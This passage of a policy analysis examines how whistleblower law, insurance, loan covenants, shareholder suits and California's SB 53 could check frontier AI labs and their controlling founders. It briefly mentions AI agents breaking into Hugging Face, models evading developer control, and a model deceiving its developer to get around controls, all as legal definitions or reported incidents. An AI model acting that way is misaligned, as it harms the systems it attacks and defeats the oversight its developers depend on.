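The danger has to be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

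It is less clear who counts as a covered employee. Tech Policy Press criticises the definition as narrow because it depends on critical safety incidents, which are limited to a few kinds of serious harm, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A member of a lab's safety team would probably qualify, but an engineer who noticed something alarming during training might not. Early drafts of the bill also covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the rules apply only to people whose employment contracts are under California law.

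A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training a model above the law's computing threshold. According to the text on FindLaw, such a company may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. A confidentiality agreement therefore cannot stop a covered employee from warning the attorney general about a catastrophic risk. But the law does not list journalists, the public or outside evaluators such as METR as permitted recipients.

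The California Legislature also required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and must share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. At a founder-controlled lab, those directors may be unable to act on what they read. Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue, would not have to provide the channel.

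A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. The court can order the lab to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

If a safety researcher learns on Monday that the founder will publish a dangerous model's weights on Friday, SB 53 lets the researcher warn the attorney general immediately and sue if the lab retaliates. But the law gives the researcher no right to stop the publication, and it sets no deadline for the attorney general to respond.

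### The federal bill

Congress had not passed a federal whistleblower law for AI when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. The leading proposal was the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who tell federal regulators, Congress or their managers about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Anyone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, back pay and damages, and an employer could not use an employment contract to force the dispute into private arbitration.

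Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand the current proposals before passing them. They point to an OpenAI safety executive who was fired in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and not for her objections. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and other employees with doubts about a launch may decide not to risk objecting.

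## Can insurers or lenders attach conditions to what a lab does?

An insurer can stop a business that no law forbids by refusing to cover it. The insurer loses only a premium by refusing, while researchers who object to a launch can lose their jobs. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the United States and its allies cut Iran's oil exports in 2012 by denying tankers carrying Iranian crude the liability insurance that nearly all major oil terminals require. Insurers have less power over an AI lab because it can train a model without any comparable insurance.

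### How an insurer changes a customer's behaviour

An insurer can put pressure on a lab by raising its price or refusing to pay claims, but it has no right to forbid a training run. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes the main tools. An insurer can charge riskier customers more and make them bear the first part of any loss. It can require precautions, as cyber insurers do when they insist on two-factor authentication. It can also monitor the customer, reject a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms, or decline to renew. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He accepts that insurance can make customers less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents.

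Insurers could learn things that a lab keeps from its investors. An applicant has to answer the insurer's questions and can lose its policy if an answer is seriously false. An insurer could ask for the results of dangerous-capability tests before agreeing to cover a lab. But policies usually last a year, a lab can finish and release several models in that time, and state laws limit an insurer's freedom to cancel early.

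### Which policies a lab needs

| Type of cover | What it mainly pays for | Could a lab do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries to other people and damage to their property | Not easily if it sells to large companies, which usually require it |
| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks on computer systems | Not easily, for the same reason |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' losses from faulty software or services | Yes, unless a customer's contract requires it |
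| Directors' and officers' | Legal costs and settlements when someone sues the company's leaders | Yes, but outside directors may refuse to serve |

Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, so it probably has no customers who could demand proof of insurance. It could train its largest model with little more than the insurance that landlords and employment law require.

Directors' and officers' insurance matters most to people who could lose their own money in a lawsuit. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that this cover is becoming more expensive for Anthropic. A rich founder can provide the cover instead of an insurer. Tesla disclosed in 2020 that it had not renewed its policy because the premiums were too high, and that Elon Musk had agreed to provide the cover personally for a year. Directors who rely on the founder for cover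 have one more reason not to oppose the founder.

### Exclusions since 2025

Most older business policies did not mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for AI accidents they had never priced. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) unit writes standard policy wording for American insurers, responded with optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", quotes the definition of generative AI as any system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", which includes almost everything a leading lab makes.

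More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. These figures overstate how much cover has disappeared, because an insurer can get approval for an exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its own.

Some insurers have gone further than the standard wording. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone could trigger the exclusion. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes "absolute" exclusions that apply to developing AI as well as using it, which would leave a lab with little useful cover. Erin Kenneally, who sells data to insurers, thinks they are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

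Insurers were already preparing for AI agents when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. ISO confirmed on July 10 that it was drafting exclusions for agents, 11 days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. A review that drew on about 700 corporate security chiefs later advised them to check how their policies defined a "user". If the word meant only an employee or contractor, the policy might not cover damage caused by a rogue agent.

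An exclusion does little to make a lab safer. It applies to careful and reckless labs alike, so neither gains anything by taking more precautions. It also ends the insurer's interest in what the lab does, since the insurer will not have to pay.

### New policies for AI

A few insurers reward precautions. AIUC sells up to $50 million of cover, and auditors test customers' products against AIUC-1, its technical standard for AI agents. Munich Re, a German insurer, pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Beazley, a British insurer, asks applicants how they govern their use of AI before it covers them.

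Most of these policies suit companies that use AI or sell products built on it. An auditor can test whether a customer-service agent leaks data, but that test reveals little about whether a lab's next model could help someone build a weapon. Insurers also struggle to judge the strongest models because labs restrict access to them. CSIS cites the broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that insurers must "price uncertainty rather than risk".

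### Labs that insure themselves

OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025), though another source told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* adds that OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion in investor funds for lawsuits. Anthropic was already using its own money to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

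Both labs have also reportedly considered a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive can hold money for future claims, but a founder who controls the lab also controls the captive, so it provides no independent check. Investors whose money goes into a reserve also don't gain an insurer's right to question the lab or require precautions.

Anthropic says in its October 2026 prospectus that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has about $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times the insurance cover OpenAI reportedly bought. A lab with that much money can manage most smaller claims without insurance, so it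 does not have to accept an insurer's conditions.

### Why a catastrophe defeats ordinary insurance

Suppose a lab worth $10 billion has a $1 billion liability policy, and its model causes $1 trillion of harm. Shareholders can lose what they invested, but they normally don't have to pay the lab's debts.

| Who bears the loss | Amount | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer | $1 billion | 0.1% |
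| The lab's shareholders | At most $10 billion | 1% |
| Victims, other insurers and taxpayers | At least $989 billion | 98.9% |

A founder who owns a fifth of the lab would lose $2 billion, or 0.2% of the harm. Victims would probably recover less than $11 billion, because much of a young lab's value is in its staff and reputation, which courts cannot sell.

This gap also distorts the decision to release the model. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $100 million and the insurer's is $10 million. Suppose the release would otherwise earn $300 million in profit. Even if the insurer charges $100 million, ten times its expected loss, the shareholders still expect to gain $100 million. The insurer would charge the same for a possible $1 billion disaster as for an equally likely $1 trillion one, because it pays $1 billion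 either way.

A bigger policy would not close the gap. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, or 2% of the harm in this example. All American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so a single disaster of this size could use up nearly all of it. Existing policies also almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, so the lab's policy might pay nothing.

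Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes to use in estimating the odds. Even ordinary AI losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. An insurer can normally balance one customer's bad year against another's good one, but if thousands of its customers use the same faulty model, they could all make claims at once.

Trout thinks competition and overconfidence do more to make labs take too much risk than the limit on what they can lose. He doubts that Musk or Sam Altman would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, a higher premium would have little effect on a founder who believes that losing the race would be worse than an accident, so the insurer would need the power to refuse.

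### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A law could give insurers that power by forbidding a lab to operate without cover. Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, based on the rules for nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover American reactors at a price operators could afford until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the act made operators strictly liable, so victims do not have to prove fault, and combined private insurance with government support.

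Each reactor site must now have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the extra cost, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together these cover roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more. Sharing the cost gives every operator a financial reason to care about safety at the other plants. A similar rule for AI would give Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to demand inspections of xAI, although they might also use the inspections to slow a competitor.

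Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed strict but limited liability for AI developers, backed by compulsory insurance. The liability would apply to events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. His 2025 article adds that the insurance requirement should cover only catastrophic risks at a few leading developers, with policies of at least about $2 billion. Developers could not use captive insurers, which are owned by the company they insure, and policies could not contain the usual exclusions.

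After talking to insurers, Trout expects few to offer more than $500 million of such cover. He therefore wants the labs to do what nuclear operators did and form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the labs refused, the government could force insurers to offer the cover jointly. One founder could not control a mutual owned by several labs, and the mutual could hire engineers who understood the models. In the example above, a $2 billion policy would still pay for only 0.2% of the harm, so the main benefit would come from the mutual's inspections and its power to refuse cover. The mutual could use that power to stop a training run only if the law required insurance before training began as well as before release.

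Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would use this power well. According to CSIS's summary of their research on cyber insurance, insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Trout replies that a single specialised insurer would face less pressure to undercut rivals. But nobody would correct such an insurer if it misjudged a model.

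CSIS points out another problem with the nuclear comparison. Regulators know where every reactor is, and a nuclear accident is a single event at one plant, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident. This objection is weaker for training, because only a few labs do the largest runs.

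Compulsory insurance could also amount to a ban if no insurer would sell the cover. Trout calls a complete halt of this kind a "pyrrhic victory", but someone who thought the next model was too dangerous to build might welcome it. Legislators would have to decide in advance what happens if nobody will insure a lab.

### Damages beyond the harm done

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a model causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Suppose an accident does $100 million of damage, and accidents like it are 1,000 times as likely as a $1 trillion disaster. The court would add about $1 billion, which a lab worth $10 billion could pay. This would give the lab a financial reason to reduce the risk before it caused a disaster it couldn't pay for.

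If the disaster were ten times as likely, the extra damages would be about $10 billion, which would bankrupt the lab. Judges would also have to estimate the odds of something that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual loss will rarely be constitutional, and even the $1 billion award would be at that level. Courts would have no chance to act if a catastrophe happened without a smaller accident first.

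### What lenders can demand

Lenders usually attach covenants to a loan, which are contractual promises about what the borrower will and won't do. When a company borrows against chips or a data centre, the usual covenants protect repayment by requiring it to provide accounts, keep the equipment insured, limit other debts and earn enough to cover its payments. If it breaks a covenant, the lender may be able to demand early repayment or seize the equipment.

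Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging. A company set up solely for the deal would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders would depend mainly on Anthropic's rent and the chips' resale value for repayment. The reported terms do not include the covenants, and no lender is publicly known to have asked an AI lab for a safety covenant.

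Banks already attach nonfinancial conditions to loans in other industries. Banks that follow the Equator Principles, a voluntary code from 2003, require environmental and social safeguards in their contracts for large projects such as dams and mines. A lender to an AI lab could require an outside safety assessment before each instalment of a loan. It could withhold an instalment quickly, whereas seizing the lab's chips might take months and would leave the lender with equipment to sell or rent out.

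Lenders have little financial reason to ask for this. They earn a fixed return if the lab pays and can lose the whole loan if it fails, so they should dislike reckless risks. But a long pause could reduce the lab's earnings and threaten repayment. Some loan conditions even encourage haste. WeWork's debt, for example, came with a deadline for going public.

A founder could avoid a safety covenant by choosing another lender, selling shares or paying cash. SpaceX can borrow against its rocket and satellite businesses as well as xAI's data centres, so a bank that refused to finance one training run might not delay it. A lab that had already drawn the whole loan could also escape the covenant by repaying early, if it had the money.

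## Can shareholders sue a controlling founder over catastrophic risk?

The people who run a company owe it fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty, and a founder who wins every vote can still lose in court for breaching them. These duties give shareholders some protection that nobody had to negotiate, whereas a lender can enforce only the conditions it bargained for. But the duties mainly protect the company and its shareholders, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

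### What a founder owes the company

Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, so its law is the usual starting point. Under the duty of care, directors and officers must inform themselves properly before they decide, and courts find a breach only if they were grossly negligent. Under the duty of loyalty, they must act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own.

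Courts review most decisions under the business judgment rule. They presume that directors without a conflict of interest were well informed and acted in good faith, and they don't ask whether the decision was wise. A founder who read the test results, took advice and released the model anyway would start with this presumption in their favor.

Delaware lets a company's charter excuse its directors from paying damages for breaches of their duty of care, even grossly negligent ones. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) notes that companies routinely use this option. The charter cannot excuse disloyalty, and it cannot protect officers against a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. A founder who is also chief executive could therefore owe damages for starting a training run with grossly inadequate testing, even if the charter protects the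 other directors.

Unlike other shareholders, a controlling shareholder owes the company some duties. Since March 2025, Delaware's definition of a controller has covered anyone who holds a majority of the votes or can choose a majority of the board. It also covers anyone with at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to have, in practice, the same power as a majority holder.

In a 2024 case about the retailer Sears Hometown, the controlling shareholder, Eddie Lampert, had removed two directors and changed the bylaws to stop the board from liquidating most of the business. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that a controller who uses votes this way may not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence, but it found that Lampert had acted in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A lab founder who replaced directors to save a training run would make the same defence.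 The 2025 amendments to Delaware corporate law freed controlling shareholders from damages for breaching their duty of care, so other shareholders seeking damages would have to prove something worse than carelessness.

### From Caremark to Boeing

The claim that best fits an ignored danger is failure of oversight, often called a Caremark claim after a 1996 case about a health-care company. The judge in that case held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that keeps them informed about what is happening inside the company. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), holding that directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. *Splitting Caremark's Atom* (Bubb and Cohen, 2026) explains that in either case, a shareholder must show that the directors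 knew they were neglecting their duties.

For two decades, such claims almost never succeeded. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019) made them more credible. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. The complaint alleged that Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The company pointed out that it had followed food regulations, but Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports that the court did not accept this as evidence that the board itself was monitoring safety. The court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell. By the same reasoning, model safety should be mission critical for a lab that makes only models.

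Boeing's shareholders sued after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The Court of Chancery let most of the claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against the officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The case then settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reported.

Shareholders sued Boeing again after a panel called a door plug flew off a 737 MAX in mid-air in January 2024, but the suit failed in August 2026. Regulators had found 97 alleged breaches of manufacturing rules, and the board had been receiving reports of safety problems for years. But two board committees oversaw safety, and the board discussed it at every meeting. Yim, Cohen and Weiden explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the court treated the reports as a sign that the oversight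 system was working. To count as a "red flag", a warning had to reach the directors, point to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm, and call for action so clearly that ignoring it implied bad faith.

A lab founder could use the 2026 ruling as a guide to avoiding liability. If the founder sets up a safety committee, puts its reports on every board agenda, listens to objections and then decides to continue, a court will probably treat that as a business decision. Directors are even safer if nobody detects the danger, because Delaware law has never treated a failure to detect a risk as enough for liability (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). A board that relied on an AI system to monitor the lab's models could say it never received a warning, although a court might then ask why the directors believed the system worked.

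Directors face a greater risk of liability if they knowingly let illegal conduct continue because it is profitable. In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), a former deputy general counsel of Regions Bank had warned the board that some overdraft fees broke federal rules. According to National Law Review, the complaint alleged that the board looked for ways to replace the revenue instead of stopping the practice. The delay lasted a year and a half, and the court let the suit continue.

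### How rarely shareholders win

Courts still dismiss most oversight claims before shareholders can question a witness. These claims are derivative, meaning they belong to the company, so a shareholder must first ask the board to sue or show that too many directors face likely liability or lack the independence to decide fairly. Showing this requires detailed facts about what each director knew. Courts do not consider a director biased just because the founder chose them.

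Claims that aren't dismissed usually end in settlements. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) lists one of $111 million at Cencora, a drug distributor accused of ignoring suspicious opioid orders, and one of $190 million at Meta. Shareholders were able to sue at Meta even though its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 61% of the votes. But the settlement was a small fraction of the roughly $7 billion claimed, and it came one day into the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025).

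Blue Bell's was the first oversight case to go through a full trial. The trial ended in March 2026, more than a decade after the outbreak, and the original plaintiff had died in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would very probably win, even though their testimony about how they monitored warnings had surprised the court.

### The company's loss and everyone else's

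Suppose a lab releases a model that helps someone cause $10 billion of damage, and the lab pays $200 million to settle the victims' claims. A shareholder who sues the founder on the lab's behalf can recover only what the lab lost, which is the $200 million plus legal costs and lost business. If the release earned $500 million, the founder may argue that the lab gained more than it lost. The victims can't bring this suit, and any damages go to the lab. The first Boeing settlement likewise compensated Boeing, while the families of the people who died had to bring their own claims.

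The law also distinguishes between legal risks and business risks. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor its exposure to subprime mortgages, because oversight duties were not meant to hold directors liable for misjudging business risk. Bubb and Cohen argue that courts now generally find a failure of oversight only when a law has been broken. They think even the neglect that preceded Silicon Valley Bank's collapse would not meet that test.

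A training run that might kill thousands of people but breaks no law would probably count as a business risk. The founder could tell the court that the company stood to gain enormously and that the board had discussed the danger. A shareholder might argue that a catastrophe would also destroy the company, but a court applying the business judgment rule would normally leave that decision to the board.

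### Turning a safety promise into a legal duty

Shareholders have a much stronger claim if the founder knowingly breaks the law. In 2011, the Court of Chancery ruled on a suit by shareholders of Massey Energy, a coal company whose mine had exploded the year before, killing 29 workers. The court said that directors cannot be loyal to a Delaware company while knowingly making it break the law for profit. The rule applies even when the profit exceeds any likely fine. Bubb and Cohen defend it on economic grounds. They argue that legislators often forbid conduct because they can't calculate its harm, so the fine is not an estimate of that harm and a company should not treat it as a price.

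California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Suppose a lab's framework says it will not train a model past a certain level of capability until an outside team has tested its safeguards. The lab's lawyers tell the founder that no team has done so, and the founder orders the run anyway to beat a competitor. Because the founder has knowingly broken a statute for profit, the business judgment rule no longer applies, and the charter can't excuse the damages. The shareholder's biggest advantage is that the court only needs to establish what the framework required and what the founder knew, not whether the model is dangerous.

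The Meta case is a partial precedent. Meta's shareholders alleged that the company's leaders had knowingly broken a 2012 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, which regulators could enforce. The court let that claim go to trial, but the parties settled before a judge decided it. No court is known to have applied the same reasoning to an AI lab.

A founder could weaken the claim before the run starts by having the lab revise its framework, which the lab writes itself. Vague wording in the framework also helps the founder. Critics say OpenAI restarted its largest run in August 2026 without defining its Critical standard. If so, a shareholder could call that a breach, assuming a court treated OpenAI's document as the framework SB 53 requires. OpenAI could reply that its existing protections were enough. Directors who honestly believed that would not have knowingly broken the law,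 even if they were wrong.

The approach also fails at labs with too little revenue to owe the framework duty, such as Safe Superintelligence, however capable their models are.

Bubb and Cohen propose making such claims easier to win by creating a separate duty to organise the company so that it obeys laws that prohibit conduct. Directors would be liable for gross negligence in attending to compliance, and the company's charter could not excuse them. Courts would not reduce the damages by the amount the company gained from breaking the law. A founder who never checked whether the lab was following its framework could then be liable without having known of a breach. But the duty would not cover a dangerous training run that broke no law.

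### What public benefit status adds

Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit against other interests. It gives directors of labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI a good defence if they delay a profitable model for safety, because shareholders can't insist that profit comes first.

Section 365 does much less to make directors choose safety. They satisfy it if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision. The public benefit doesn't create a duty to outsiders, so someone the model might harm can't sue to enforce the section. If directors have no conflict of interest, their failure to balance interests as the section requires also doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith when a court decides whether they are excused from damages, unless the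 charter provides otherwise.

Under section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over how its directors balance profit against other interests. At a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. Plaintiffs would therefore need $200 million of stock at a private lab worth $10 billion, but only $2 million at a listed lab worth $1 trillion. At OpenAI, the nonprofit and Microsoft each held about a quarter of the company after its 2025 restructuring, so either could have sued alone.

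A founder may also be able to drop the company's benefit corporation status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, which started as a Nevada benefit corporation, had given up that status by May 2024.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments and private waivers

In March 2025 Delaware passed Senate Bill 21, which made it harder to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. If an informed committee of disinterested directors approves such a deal, a court generally can't block it or award damages. For most deals other than a buyout of the remaining shareholders, a vote of disinterested shareholders has the same effect. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld these protections in February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (Skadden, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*, 2026). They would matter if a lab rented its data centre from another of the founder's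 companies, but they would not cover an ordinary training run, which is not a deal with the founder.

Senate Bill 21 also limited shareholders' access to company records, which is a bigger obstacle to a safety claim. Shareholders usually inspect records before suing so they can describe what the directors knew. Delaware now limits these inspections to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, with narrow exceptions. If staff reported a frightening test result to the founder in a chat message and nobody told the board, shareholders might never find it. According to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026), the court also upheld the act's retroactive effect.

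Many shareholders of private labs have even less access to company records, because venture investors commonly waive their inspection rights and some start-ups require employees to do the same when they receive stock.

Waivers of the right to sue are less of an obstacle to this kind of claim. In *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023), investors had promised not to sue over a future sale of their company. The Court of Chancery held that sophisticated investors can make such a narrow promise, but that the promise could not protect directors who intentionally harmed the investors. A promise about a sale would not cover a training run, and a broader one would probably not protect a founder who knowingly broke the law.

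### Nevada and Texas

A founder can incorporate the lab in a state whose law gives founders more protection from shareholder suits. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025) notes that Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Thinking Machines Lab, has moved its legal home to Nevada and encourages other technology companies to do the same.

| | Delaware | Nevada | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a shareholder must usually prove to win damages from a director | Disloyalty or bad faith, if the charter excuses breaches of care | A breach involving intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law | A breach involving fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law |
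| Minimum stake for a derivative suit | None, except in suits over the public benefit balance | None | Up to 3% of the shares, if a listed company adopts the rule |

All three states make directors liable for knowingly breaking the law, so a founder who knowingly violated a safety framework could in principle be liable in any of them. In Texas, the greater difficulty is finding someone who is allowed to sue.

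Delaware judges can intervene when a company uses its rules unfairly, whereas Texas, which passed Senate Bill 29 in 2025, now generally enforces any terms that its statutes permit and that investors have been told about (Chatman 2026, *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance*). Chatman sees SpaceX's share sale as a test of whether investors will accept such terms. Pension funds object that they may have to hold SpaceX through index funds even if they dislike the terms.

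### Suing SpaceX

xAI was a Nevada company, but its outside investors now own shares in SpaceX, which is a Texas one. SpaceX's bylaws bar derivative suits by anyone with less than 3% of its shares, as Fortune (2026) reported. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, the minimum stake is:

0.03 × $1,750 billion = $52.5 billion

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its public offering, so a plaintiff would need stock worth 70% of that amount. Even if the bylaws let several funds combine their shares, few groups could reach that total. Google and Fidelity together bought nearly 10% of SpaceX in 2015, so Google's parent company may still be above the threshold. But Google's parent competes with xAI, and SpaceX could argue that the lawsuit was meant to slow a rival.

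A shareholder who owned enough stock would then face the rules in SpaceX's bylaws on where and how to sue. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that claims about fiduciary duties go to the Texas Business Court, without a jury. Arbitration, meaning private hearings instead of court, applies only if a court finally rules that the Texas Business Court can't hear a claim exclusively, and the state courts in Houston are the last resort. Press accounts often say, less precisely, that SpaceX forces all disputes into arbitration.

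Arbitration matters more for claims that SpaceX misled investors, for instance about the safety of its models. The Texas court can't hear many of these claims because federal courts have exclusive power over them. The bylaws also forbid class actions in any forum, so each investor must bring a separate claim over what may be a small loss. If investors file more than three similar claims within three years, all but the first have to wait, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. The result of the first claim does not bind the others. Courts have not settled whether all these restrictions are enforceable.

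Delaware has banned bylaws that force shareholders to arbitrate disputes about a company's internal affairs. A Delaware lab that wanted SpaceX's full set of protections would therefore have to reincorporate in another state or persuade a court that federal arbitration law overrides the ban.

### An order beforehand or damages afterwards

A court can act before harm occurs by issuing an injunction, an order that forbids or requires something. In autumn 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery stopped the internet company Cloudflare from changing its share structure to keep its two founders in control. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the shareholders had shown a reasonable chance of proving that the committee behind the plan had acted to appease the founders. Cloudflare then received permission to seek an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Catching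 Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*.

The Cloudflare shareholders knew about the plan before it took effect, and the court could freeze it without disrupting the company's daily work. Shareholders in a private lab may not know a training run has started. They would also have to show that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair, and the court would weigh this against the cost of leaving an expensive cluster idle. Judges can be cautious even when the evidence of wrongdoing is strong. In the Massey case, the judge thought the claims of knowing law-breaking were plausible but refused to block the company's sale. The sale ended the former shareholders' right to sue on Massey's behalf, and the court dismissed their claims in 2017.

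Suppose a Delaware lab starts a 90-day training run in breach of its safety framework, and a shareholder hears a rumour about it on day 10. The lab has five business days to answer a request for records. If it refuses, the shareholder has to sue for them, which commonly takes months, so the run would probably finish first. But if the shareholder receives the founder's written order and the lawyers' warning on day 10, a judge could temporarily halt the run within days, while most of it remains. An employee who leaked those documents would take a serious risk, because SB 53 does not protect reports to shareholders.

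An injunction could therefore stop a long training run only if someone gave a shareholder clear proof of a knowing violation early enough. It is even less likely to stop a release that the founder decides on and carries out the same day.

Damages come years too late to stop a dangerous decision, but the prospect of paying them might make some founders more careful. A founder who expects the model to earn hundreds of billions of dollars may not worry about a settlement the size of Meta's. The other directors have more to fear, because a judgment could ruin them. They can't outvote the founder, but they can protect themselves by objecting in writing, which would later help prove that the founder knew about the risk.

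## Do frontier AI laws let a regulator stop training or release?

A regulator could in principle block a dangerous model before it harmed anyone, whereas shareholders usually sue afterwards. In the United States, a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and a power company may not run a reactor without a federal license. No American law written for the most advanced AI models gives an official similar power. The European Union can require a lab to withdraw a model from the EU market, and China checks chatbots before the public can use them, but neither has a clear power to stop a training run.

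### What California requires

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers two classes of developer. A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a lab can't stay under the threshold by treating later training as a separate project. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The statute, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, puts most duties on large frontier developers.

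A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. But the company sets its own thresholds, and the statute doesn't require it to promise to stop when a model reaches one.

California doesn't require a lab to announce a training run. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role. The report can come out at the same time as the model, so people outside the company may have no time to object before the release. Internal use doesn't require this report, but large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment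 of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face injured nobody, so California law would probably require OpenAI to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in this way.

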